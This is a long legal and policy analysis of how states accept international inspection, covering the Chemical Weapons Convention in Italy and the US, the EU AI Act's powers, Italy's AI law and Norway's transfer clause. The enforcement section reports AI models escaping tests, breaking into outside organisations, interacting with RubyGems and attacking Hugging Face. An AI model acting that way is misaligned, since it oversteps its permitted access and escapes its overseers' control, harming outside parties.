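The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member, with no exception like the one for the five nuclear-weapon states. Each member must destroy its chemical weapons, never make more, and open its private chemical industry to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Italy and the United States had both joined by then, but only Italy had a constitutional clause on limiting sovereignty, so comparing how they admitted the inspectors is a rough test of what such a clause adds.

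Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW until 2018. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

### How the inspections work

The treaty bans toxic chemicals unless their owner needs them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) explains that this definition is broad so that it covers chemicals nobody has yet discovered. Inspectors need something more definite, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, along with close precursors that have no significant civilian use. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry typically makes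 in small quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it usually makes in bulk. Larger plants that make other organic chemicals must also report, since some could switch to making weapons.

An AI treaty could likewise forbid dangerous systems in general terms and use a compute threshold to decide whom to inspect. It could also copy the Convention's method for updating its lists of chemicals. Members can make technical changes through a simplified procedure that requires neither ratification nor consensus, and in 2019 they used it to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1. For Italy, this procedure is a small limitation of sovereignty, because other states could change Italian firms' duties without a vote in the Italian Parliament.

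Firms tell their own government which chemicals they make, use and trade, and the government passes the information to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, reports on the past year are due within 90 days after the year ends, and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the new year begins.

Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate and that no site is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW chooses sites mainly by risk, while spreading its visits across countries, and must give at least 24 hours' notice. It had carried out nearly 5,000 industry inspections by 2023. It normally plans 241 a year, but it cut this to 200 for 2024 and 2025 and expected to return to 241 in 2026.

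A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The suspected state may get only twelve hours' notice and has no right to refuse. The 41-state Executive Council can cancel a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty.

When the team arrives, the state can protect its secrets through what the treaty calls managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random, but it must then try to address the inspectors' concerns in some other way. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The state may also take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, provided it does not use them to hide a violation.

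No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018. They bombed Syrian targets a week later instead. A state that requests an inspection risks embarrassment if the team finds nothing, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own.

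The OPCW's staff cannot make up for this reluctance. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025), Fernando Arias, then its head, told the Executive Council that his staff cannot start an investigation themselves. Iran had said that summer that bombs had hit a chemical site near Tehran. Arias replied that no site Iran had declared was hit, so the OPCW could not act on its own. An AI agency that could inspect an undeclared data centre only after one government accused another might never use the power. Letting its staff start such inspections would make the threat of inspection more credible, but it would further limit members' sovereignty.

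The record on trade secrets is better. The OPCW has a 20-member commission to deal with breaches of confidentiality. According to the Camera dei Deputati's *Relazione sullo stato di esecuzione della Convenzione sulle armi chimiche* (2026), the few breaches so far have been minor, and none has needed the commission's attention.

### Italy: an ordinary law and its repairs

Italy was slow to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had helped to negotiate. The Senate's foreign affairs committee repeatedly pressed the government for a bill, which it received on 15 June 1995. The Senate amended and passed the bill within six weeks, and it became Law 496 on 18 November. This ordinary law authorised ratification, required firms to report their activities and give international inspectors free access, and made it a crime to obstruct the inspectors.

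Each member must have a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. Law 496 gave the foreign ministry this role but not the staff, money or powers to perform it. The government acknowledged this in October 1996 when it presented a second bill, Senato della Repubblica's *Norme di attuazione e modifiche della legge 18 novembre 1995, n. 496* (1996). It estimated that the treaty applied to hundreds of thousands of compounds in Italy. Most of the chemical firms were small or medium-sized, and many belonged to no trade association that could explain their duties.

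Parliament passed the amendments on 4 April 1997, 25 days before the treaty took effect. The amendments created a dedicated office in the foreign ministry and let the ministry order its own inspections, which firms also had to allow. A later Italian Senate report contains a complaint that Parliament then had to pass a third law.

The sharpest dispute was over penalties. The government wanted to let courts punish obstruction with either a prison sentence of up to five years or a fine of 50 to 250 million lire. Senators had removed that choice in 1995 so that a company director could not avoid prison by paying a fine. In the committee's report, Senato della Repubblica's *Norme di attuazione e modifiche della legge 18 novembre 1995, n. 496* (1997), Senator Migone argued that fines would never deter industrial companies or large trading firms. He called the government's proposal an act of arrogance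 and naivety by some legislative office. The committee kept the tougher 1995 rule.

The constitutional question attracted much less attention. The 1996 bill mentions neither Article 11 nor Article 14, which protects the home and, according to courts, some business premises. The Senate's Constitutional Affairs Committee approved the bill in a single sentence. A United Nations table of national weapons laws cites Article 10 of the Constitution, on customary international law, alongside Law 496, but not Article 11.

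This silence does not prove that Article 11 was irrelevant. By 1995 the Constitutional Court had long accepted that Parliament could transfer powers to international bodies by ordinary law, so nobody needed to argue the point again. Article 14 also largely avoids the problem of searches, because it lets special laws regulate inspections for public health and safety, or for economic and tax purposes, without the judicial order that an ordinary search needs. Law 496 could count as such a law. But this exception does not settle whether the inspectors may work for an international body, and Article 11 is the natural basis for allowing that.

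In 2025 the OPCW inspected six Italian chemical and pharmaceutical plants and found no violations. Italian officials accompanied the inspectors from their arrival in the country and watched all their work. More than 200 Italian firms must file declarations. At six inspections a year, an average firm would wait over thirty years for a visit, though riskier plants can expect one sooner.

### The United States: warrants and a power to refuse

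Opponents had more leverage in Washington, because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of senators present. The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The Senate's resolution made the conditions binding on the President (U.S. Senate, 1997). Clinton promised to carry them out, but said that a condition could not change how the Constitution divides authority.

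Supporters of the treaty had removed some harsher conditions. One would have kept the United States out until the other members agreed to delete one article and amend another. In the Congressional Record, a senator called this condition "a killer, plain and simple", because any single member could veto such amendments.

One of the remaining conditions concerned searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a criminal search normally requires a judge's warrant based on probable cause (good reason to suspect a crime). A treaty cannot remove this protection, because the Supreme Court held in Reid v. Covert (1957) that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits.

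Businesses have some protection too. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to admit a workplace safety inspector. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that a judge could grant one without any suspicion of wrongdoing if the firm was chosen under a neutral plan. Firms in a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, cannot insist on a warrant. Routine OPCW inspections fit the Barlow's rule fairly well, but challenge inspections do not, because they start from another government's suspicion, which an American judge might find unconvincing.

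Clinton certified in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 105-77* that he would meet the condition on searches. Congress wrote the search procedure into law in October 1998, about eighteen months after the treaty took effect. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason".

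If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. The judge normally hears only the government's side. The judge must promptly issue the warrant if the government swears that the site is subject to inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the agreed method, and that the visit stays within set limits. One limit, which matches the treaty's ceiling, is 20 routine inspections a year across the country at plants making Schedule 3 or unlisted organic chemicals. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law.

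Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not see a firm's research, patent, pricing, financial or personnel data. The U.S. Code also lets a firm sue the United States if an OPCW inspector's actions deprive it of property without just compensation. Italy's fund for victims of German war crimes is similar, since the state pays so that an international obligation can remain in force. Such a rule would reassure an AI company worried that inspectors might leak its model.

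Two other provisions are much harder to reconcile with the treaty. The President may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to any laboratory outside the country. The treaty gives members no general right to refuse inspections. It also forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not have openly exempted itself when it ratified.

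Defenders of the American law can point out that samples may reveal trade secrets, that American laboratories can analyse them, and that a President would break the treaty only by actually refusing an inspection it requires. But a government with something to hide could pass a similar law and cite the American one as a precedent.

### American doubts about binding international power

Some American lawyers have wider objections to international bodies with binding powers. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the non-delegation doctrine Congress may let others fill in the details of a law only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court set that test in J. W. Hampton v. United States (1928). It has not struck down a law for failing the test since 1935, and it rejected another challenge in FCC v. Consumers' Research in June 2025. These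 critics want a stricter standard for international bodies. They argue that Congress can question a federal agency's officials and cut its budget, but has little influence over how a majority of other governments votes in an international body.

A federal appeals court raised this concern in 2006. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans the pesticide methyl bromide, but its member states decide how much each country may exempt for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more than those decisions permitted. The court ruled that the decisions were political commitments between states, not law that American judges could enforce. It said that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegation. An international AI agency's licensing decisions would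 face the same objection.

The US Constitution's Appointments Clause is another obstacle. It reserves the choice of federal officers to the President, the Senate, the courts and heads of departments, and Buckley v. Valeo (1976) applied it to anyone who exercises significant authority under American law. An official of an international AI agency who stopped a training run in California would arguably exercise such authority without a valid appointment.

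Supporters of international bodies reply that the bodies' officials hold no American office and act under a treaty. They can also cite the panels, which include Canadian members, that have reviewed some American import duties in place of US courts since 1989. A constitutional challenge to the panels failed on procedural grounds in 1997, so the courts have neither struck down nor clearly upheld the arrangement.

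American courts may also decline to apply a treaty directly. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had denied 51 Mexicans on death row their rights to consular help, and ordered it to review their cases. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that this judgment did not bind American courts. It reasoned that Article 94 of the UN Charter only commits governments to take action, so Congress would have to pass a law to make the judgment binding on courts. It also held that the President could not order Texas to comply, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

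The Italian Constitutional Court bases the binding force of ICJ rulings on Article 11, and it had to strike down part of an execution law before Italian judges could disregard one of those rulings. Italy's practice of giving treaties domestic effect by statute explains some of this difference. Even so, the contrast is better evidence for the value of Article 11 than anything in the chemical inspections.

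An implementing law would solve the Medellín problem, as it did for chemical inspections, but such laws have limits too. Federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the 1998 act after she spread toxic chemicals on the car door, letterbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the act to reach such a local crime. Justices Scalia and Thomas would also have held that a treaty cannot give Congress powers it otherwise lacks. That view would pose little threat to an AI treaty, since Congress can already regulate frontier developers under its power over interstate commerce.

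Congress could avoid most of these objections by leaving the final decision with an American regulator. If the AI agency recommended refusing a licence, the regulator would have to follow the recommendation or explain publicly why not. This would probably be constitutional, but the agency would have the least authority in the United States, where it would have the most to supervise.

### Did Article 11 make Italy's acceptance fuller?

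Italy accepted the chemical inspectors more fully than the United States did. The Fourth Amendment explains only part of the difference. It probably required some kind of warrant when a firm refused entry, but it did not require the President's power to refuse inspections or the ban on exporting samples. Congress chose both, and could have done so even if the US Constitution had contained a clause like Article 11.

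The two countries' interests explain more. The United States had one of the world's two largest chemical arsenals and many defence sites to protect. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the country's global responsibilities as a superpower already made it an exception under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and should do the same for its chemical weapons. The Senate rejected that conclusion when it agreed to give up the arsenal, but the President's power to refuse inspections reflects a similar belief that American security deserves an exception.

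Italy's chemical weapons were mostly left over from before 1946. Its chemical industry exported over 40% of its output, and the treaty provided for freer trade among members and restrictions on trade with non-members. Italy therefore had much to gain from accepting inspections, which would expose few secrets. Britain, which has no written constitution, also admits OPCW inspectors under a 1996 act.

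The best argument for Article 11 is that it lets Parliament limit sovereignty by simple majority. In the US Senate, sceptics could demand conditions because eight more votes against the Convention would have defeated it. But Italy's senators hardly disagreed about joining, and the committee backed the 1997 amendments unanimously, so a two-thirds requirement would probably not have blocked either. The clause would matter more for an AI treaty that was controversial, as the European treaties were in the 1950s, or that let the agency license training runs as well as inspect data centres.

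Article 11's equality condition also did not protect Italy from the American exceptions. The treaty gives both countries the same duties, so it met the condition when Parliament approved it in 1995. Three years later, Congress gave the President the power to refuse inspections, and Italian plants have been more open to inspection than American ones since then. An AI treaty could discourage such exceptions by suspending the voting rights of any member whose national law allowed it to refuse inspectors, but this rule would bind the United States only if it agreed to it.

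## The EU AI Act: oversight Italy has already transferred

Italy has already handed part of the oversight of frontier AI to a supranational body. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, have them taken off the EU market and fine the companies. It acts through its AI Office under the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation. The Italian Parliament did not have to approve these powers separately, because it had already approved the European treaties on the basis of Article 11.

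The Act therefore never had to pass Article 11's purpose test by itself. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. Governments vote on such laws by qualified majority, so the others could have outvoted Italy. Federico Casolari, in a chapter of Mezzetti's *Science, Technology and Law* (2024), doubts that Article 114 extends this far. The EU has no general power to protect fundamental rights, yet he counts 105 mentions of them in the Act. He thinks the EU reinterpreted its market power to assert "digital sovereignty", and asks how long this can continue before it damages the division of powers between the EU and its members.

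The Court of Justice does enforce some limits. In 2000 it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because the EU's power to regulate the internal market did not cover it. But a state that joins an organisation with broadly worded powers should expect it to regulate things nobody foresaw. Italians never had a separate vote on sharing control of AI models with the EU.

### Which models the Act covers

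Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document how the model works, give information to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act exempts free, open-source models from some of the documentation.

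Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold that Belfield describes. On Belfield's figures, GPT-4 would have exceeded the Act's threshold in 2023. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Because better training methods make any fixed threshold outdated, the Commission can change it without new legislation.

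Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control among these risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out one way to comply.

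### The Commission's powers

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request documents and information directly from developers. As under Article 47 of the coal and steel treaty, a company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt an evaluation.

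This inspection power covers only the model. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that, unlike two other EU laws on digital companies, the Act does not directly empower the Commission to interview staff or inspect premises. The Commission can do so only when it acts as a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on sale are safe. The AI Office can therefore read a model's code, but unlike Euratom's inspectors, it has no general right to enter a site, so it could not search a data centre for an undeclared training run.

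Article 93 of the Act comes closest to a stop order. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of the provision, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, or that it reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request. The AI Office can hold talks with the developer first, and if the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. Article 93 can take a model off the European market, but it doesn't end the model's training or its use elsewhere, and a recall would achieve little once people had downloaded copies.

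The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €600 million. That is a lower rate than in the EU's other digital laws. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* (Patroni Griffi, 2026) gives maximums of 6% for breaches of the rules on online platforms and 10%, or 20% for repeat offenders, under the rules on dominant digital companies.

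Developers have a right to be heard before the Commission acts, except in emergencies. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so the Act provides the independent court that the Italian Constitutional Court required in the San Michele case.

The Act requires no licence. A company could begin a training run of any size in Lombardy after notifying the Commission, and could release the model without approval. Italy has given the Commission the power to require reports, evaluate models and issue market-wide stop orders, but not the licensing power that PauseAI wants. This is because the Act is a product law, and EU product rules generally let a manufacturer sell first and authorities intervene if something is wrong. That approach works better for household appliances than for a product that might do its worst damage before it is sold.

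### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. It attracted attention mainly for delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, by 12 to 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, stresses that they withdrew nothing already in force and added two bans, which took effect on 2 December.

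The amendments moved power over frontier developers towards Brussels. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on a model from the same corporate group. It also supervises systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sells Italians a chatbot based on an OpenAI model, the AI Office, rather than any Italian agency, supervises both the chatbot and the model.

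This may partly close the gap in access to premises, because market surveillance authorities in the EU can normally make unannounced visits. The AI Office could perhaps use that power to enter a developer's offices in Dublin or Milan while checking a chatbot, but not to enter a data centre in Texas.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests concerned protection against security threats, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests are a preliminary step that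 may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further. Both companies disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss such incidents. A month earlier, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had told the companies to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission has not announced a recall or a fine.

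The reporting duty has already failed at least once. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not file the required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the later attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. Because the AI Office relies on companies to report their own accidents, it needs another way to learn of them, and it now has a secure channel for whistleblowers.

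The AI Office also has few staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Across the whole office, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes it as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. On that view, the Commission may have no power over a model that escapes from a laboratory before its release.

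The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The text partly supports this view, because the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A model that breaks into a real company is arguably operating in those conditions, whatever its developer intended. But the developer can reply that it planned a simulated test, and that an accident does not make it a real-world test.

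The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a duty to prevent loss of control would achieve little if it began only at release. But the narrower reading fits the wording of the exclusion at least as well, and a court may eventually have to choose between them. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by stating that the agency's powers begin when training starts.

Even if the Commission clearly won, a practical problem would remain. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is now using another. He suggests measures aimed at future incidents, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company fixes the safety problem.

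### Defence and the limits of market access

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it does cover a model sold to both banks and armies. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU could not easily have claimed this power, and Italy still holds it. Before an AI agency could inspect Italian military projects, Italy would have to grant it that power itself, and Article 11 would have to support the transfer directly.

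Another gap is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the Commission cannot send officials into their laboratories. The Act does cover any company that places a model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's leverage is access to its customers, so a company that wants to sell in Italy must answer the AI Office's questions wherever it trained the model.

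This leverage is considerable, because few companies would give up a market of some 450 million people, but it weakens when the stakes for the developer are highest. A company could avoid most of the Act by keeping a model for its own research or releasing it everywhere except Europe, and the model's dangers could still reach Europeans. Only an agreement that included the United States and China could deal with that, which is the best reason for Italy to want an international agency as well as the AI Office.

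Patroni Griffi, who teaches constitutional law in Naples, thinks global governance of AI still looks "largely utopian" and regards the EU as the natural place for common rules. He sees the Act as applying an old constitutional idea, limiting power, to private companies that can have more influence than states. On this account, Italy gave up very little in practice, because it could hardly have controlled these companies alone.

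### Italy's own AI law

Italy was the first EU country to supplement the AI Act with a comprehensive national law. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 names two authorities under the Act: AgID, which manages the digitalisation of public services, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency. ACN supervises the market and can inspect and penalise companies, while AgID accredits the bodies that certify AI systems. The law also covers health care, employment, the professions, the courts and criminal law.

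The law also pursues technological sovereignty by directing the state to promote AI in small and medium-sized Italian firms and to help new companies obtain high-quality data. One article forbids uses of AI that would harm democratic political life or the freedom of public debate. Neither the law nor the EU Act covers national security or the armed forces.

In *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Matteo Paolanti welcomes the protection of democracy but asks who will decide when AI has harmed public debate. He fears that without clear guidance from the courts, the article could become an empty symbol or a means of government control. The worry is reasonable, because AgID and ACN both answer to the government. He also warns that if every member state favoured its own companies in this way, Europe could end up with 27 separate AI markets. He thinks too much of the law depends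 on decrees the government had yet to write.

The warning about fragmentation applies less to frontier models than to other AI. Law 132 adds no obligations for general-purpose models beyond those in the EU Act, and the AI Office supervises their developers. If an Italian provision conflicted with the Act, Italian judges and officials would have to set it aside under the Granital rule. National authorities matter more for the high-risk systems that other companies build, where delay has been a bigger problem than rivalry. By March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

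The "sovereignty" sought in Law 132 is largely industrial policy. Italy can use the law to promote Italian companies and protect Italian elections, but not to take back the supervision of frontier models.

### Who may sign an AI treaty

Italy might not be free to join an international AI agency on its own. If an agreement could affect the EU's common rules or alter their scope, only the EU may conclude it. The Court of Justice established this principle in 1971, in a case about road transport, and the EU treaties now contain it. The principle applies even if the agreement and the EU rules do not match exactly, so long as EU law already covers most of the area. In 2014 the Court applied this test to a planned Council of Europe convention on broadcasters' rights and ruled that the member states could not negotiate it alongside the EU.

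The Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, has since produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention of 2024. The treaty requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but gives them more freedom in dealing with private companies. Parties report on what they have done, but no inspectors verify their reports.

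The EU signed the convention in September 2024. According to Casolari, the EU will conclude it as an "EU-only agreement", again on the basis of Article 114. Italy helped to found the Council of Europe but will not become a party to the convention in its own name, so its Parliament will not vote on ratification under Article 80. The convention will still bind Italy once it binds the EU, and it will rank above ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. Italy's influence lies in the EU Council, where it has one vote among 27 governments.

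A treaty with inspectors and licences would be harder to classify. The case for EU control is strong for testing models or removing them from sale, because the Act already regulates both. The case seems weaker for licensing, since the Act has no licences. But according to its preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. If Italy joined a licensing agency by itself, a developer could argue that the licence was a forbidden restriction. An Italian judge who agreed would have to disregard the execution law, even though Parliament had passed it under Article 11.

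The government could answer that it had acted for national security, which remains its own responsibility. That argument would be convincing for military laboratories but much less so for a company training a commercial chatbot.

Such a treaty would therefore probably need signatures from both the EU and its member states, much like the 1973 agreement on nuclear inspections. If the agency admitted only states, as many UN bodies do, the EU could authorise its members to join on its behalf. It did this in 2014 for an International Labour Organization convention on domestic workers, because the EU cannot be a party to such conventions. Either way, Italy would need the agreement of its European partners and a majority in its Parliament.

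## Norway and Denmark: stricter clauses for transferring power

Norway and Denmark both joined the September 2026 call for an international body on frontier AI, and their constitutions have clauses that serve much the same purpose as Article 11. The formal requirements for using these clauses are much stricter. Italy needs only an ordinary law, while Norway needs a three-quarters majority in Parliament and Denmark needs a five-sixths majority or a referendum.

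### Section 115 and its unwritten exception

Norway's Parliament, the Storting, adopted its clause in 1962, inspired by the Danish one. The clause, now section 115, lets an international organisation exercise powers that normally belong to the Norwegian state. The purpose must be to secure international peace and security or to promote international legal order and cooperation. Norway must belong to the organisation or be joining it, and the powers must lie within a limited field and cannot include changing the Constitution. Two thirds of the Storting must be present and three quarters must agree. If all 169 members attend, 43 can block a transfer.

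*Innst. 464 S (2025–2026)*, a Storting committee report from June 2026, notes that the Storting has used this procedure only twice, in 1992 to join the European Economic Area (EEA) and in 2016 for financial supervision. The EEA brings Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein into the EU's single market. Because these three countries are outside the EU, the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) and the EFTA Court do much of the work there that the European Commission and the Court of Justice do in the EU.

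The Storting has approved every other transfer, including 22 in the EEA area, under section 26, which deals with treaties in general and needs only a simple majority. Section 26 does not mention transfers of power, but successive governments, advised by the Justice Ministry's lawyers, developed the view that a simple majority is enough if a transfer is *lite inngripende*, literally "not very intrusive". The Supreme Court endorsed this exception in a 2021 opinion on EU railway rules. The exception also covers organisations that Norway does not belong to, although a larger transfer to one of those would require a constitutional amendment.

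### The ACER case

The EU created its Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators, ACER, in 2009. ACER can settle questions about cross-border power cables if the national regulators have not agreed within six months or jointly ask it to decide. For Norway, ACER only drafts the decision. ESA adopts it, usually almost unchanged, and addresses it to the Norwegian energy regulator, which must carry it out. In practice the regulator does this by giving orders to Statnett, the state company that runs the grid. The Norwegian government is not allowed to tell the regulator what to do.

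ESA also gained a more direct power. If the Norwegian authorities fail to supply certain information, ESA can demand it from energy companies and fine those that refuse up to 1% of their annual turnover. The High Authority had the same ceiling for coal and steel firms in 1952.

The government told the Storting that the transfer of power was minor enough for section 26. On 22 March 2018 the Storting voted 72 to 24 against using section 115, then approved the energy package by simple majority. No to the EU, a campaign group, sued that November. The state argued that the courts should not hear the case, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that they could.

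The group said the regulator was Norwegian only in name because it obeyed ESA rather than the government. The group also blamed the energy package for higher electricity prices. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), all 17 justices ruled for the state.

The Court considered what kind of power Norway had transferred, how narrow the field was, whether Norway took part on equal terms, whether its authorities could repair any bad effects, and how important the affected interests were to society. Three of these tests went partly against the state, because Norway has no vote in ACER, its government can do little about a decision it dislikes, and electricity is vital to the whole country. But ACER and ESA could not set prices, order new cables or grant licences, and the Court thought any effect of their decisions on prices would be marginal. They could step in only when the regulators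 had failed to agree or had asked them to. The power to fine was more serious, but it covered very few companies and nobody had used it.

No to the EU also wanted the Court to consider earlier transfers in the same field, because many small transfers can add up to a large one. The Court accepted that this was a real danger but found no duty to add the transfers up. It reasoned that neither the Constitution nor the Storting's practice required this, and that judges would struggle to decide which transfers belonged together. It left open whether there might be exceptions.

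Norwegian judges normally defer to the Storting on how public bodies share power. The Court held that transfers abroad deserve closer review, because section 115 protects a parliamentary minority and, through it, the voters. The Storting's considered view carries great weight when there is reasonable doubt about whether a transfer is minor, but the courts must overrule the Storting if it has clearly chosen the wrong procedure.

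### How far the exception stretches

The law professors Eirik Holmøyvik and Christoffer Conrad Eriksen think this reasoning is circular. They argue, as quoted in the June 2026 report, that the Court treats the Storting's practice as constitutional because it is the Storting's practice, and that section 115 no longer has any meaning. The best reply is that requiring a three-quarters majority to transfer any technical power would let a quarter of the Storting obstruct routine cooperation. However, the drafters of section 115 could have written an exception for small transfers but did not.

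A March 2026 bill, *Prop. 87 LS (2025–2026)*, shows how the exception can grow. In it, the Norwegian government proposed letting ESA demand information from almost any company during a formal investigation into state subsidies. A company that failed to answer a binding demand could face a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover, plus penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complied. The Justice Ministry's lawyers could not conclude in 2014 that these powers were minor, but in 2025 they decided that they were, mainly because of the two Supreme Court rulings. Harper (2026), in *Prosedyreforordningen på 1-2-3*, a fact sheet for No to the EU, calls this reasoning unconvincing because the Court had largely endorsed the lawyers' own earlier opinions.

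The government could point out that ESA opens only about two such investigations a year against Norway, and that the Commission has never fined anyone under the same rules. It also conceded that neither Supreme Court case had been close, so it is still hard to say where the limit lies. On 2 June, 48 of 101 members voted to ask the Supreme Court about the bill, just short of the number needed. The new rules became law that month.

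The left-wing Red party proposed amending the Constitution so that every transfer of power would need a three-quarters majority. The Storting rejected the proposal in early November (Vermes, 2026, *De banker gjennom EUs lover*). Even the Progress Party, which criticises the EEA agreement, voted against the proposal.

### Could Norway accept an order to stop a training run?

Norway's hydropower attracts data centres, so an AI agency might one day want to stop a training run there. How Norway could approve the agency's treaty would depend largely on who received the agency's orders. Section 115 covers decisions that bind people and companies in Norway, but generally not those that bind only the Norwegian state. If the agency ordered the government to stop the run, a simple majority could probably approve the treaty, however much was at stake. If the agency instead sent the order, as ESA does,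 to an independent Norwegian regulator that had to obey, this would count as a transfer of power under the ACER judgment, though only just.

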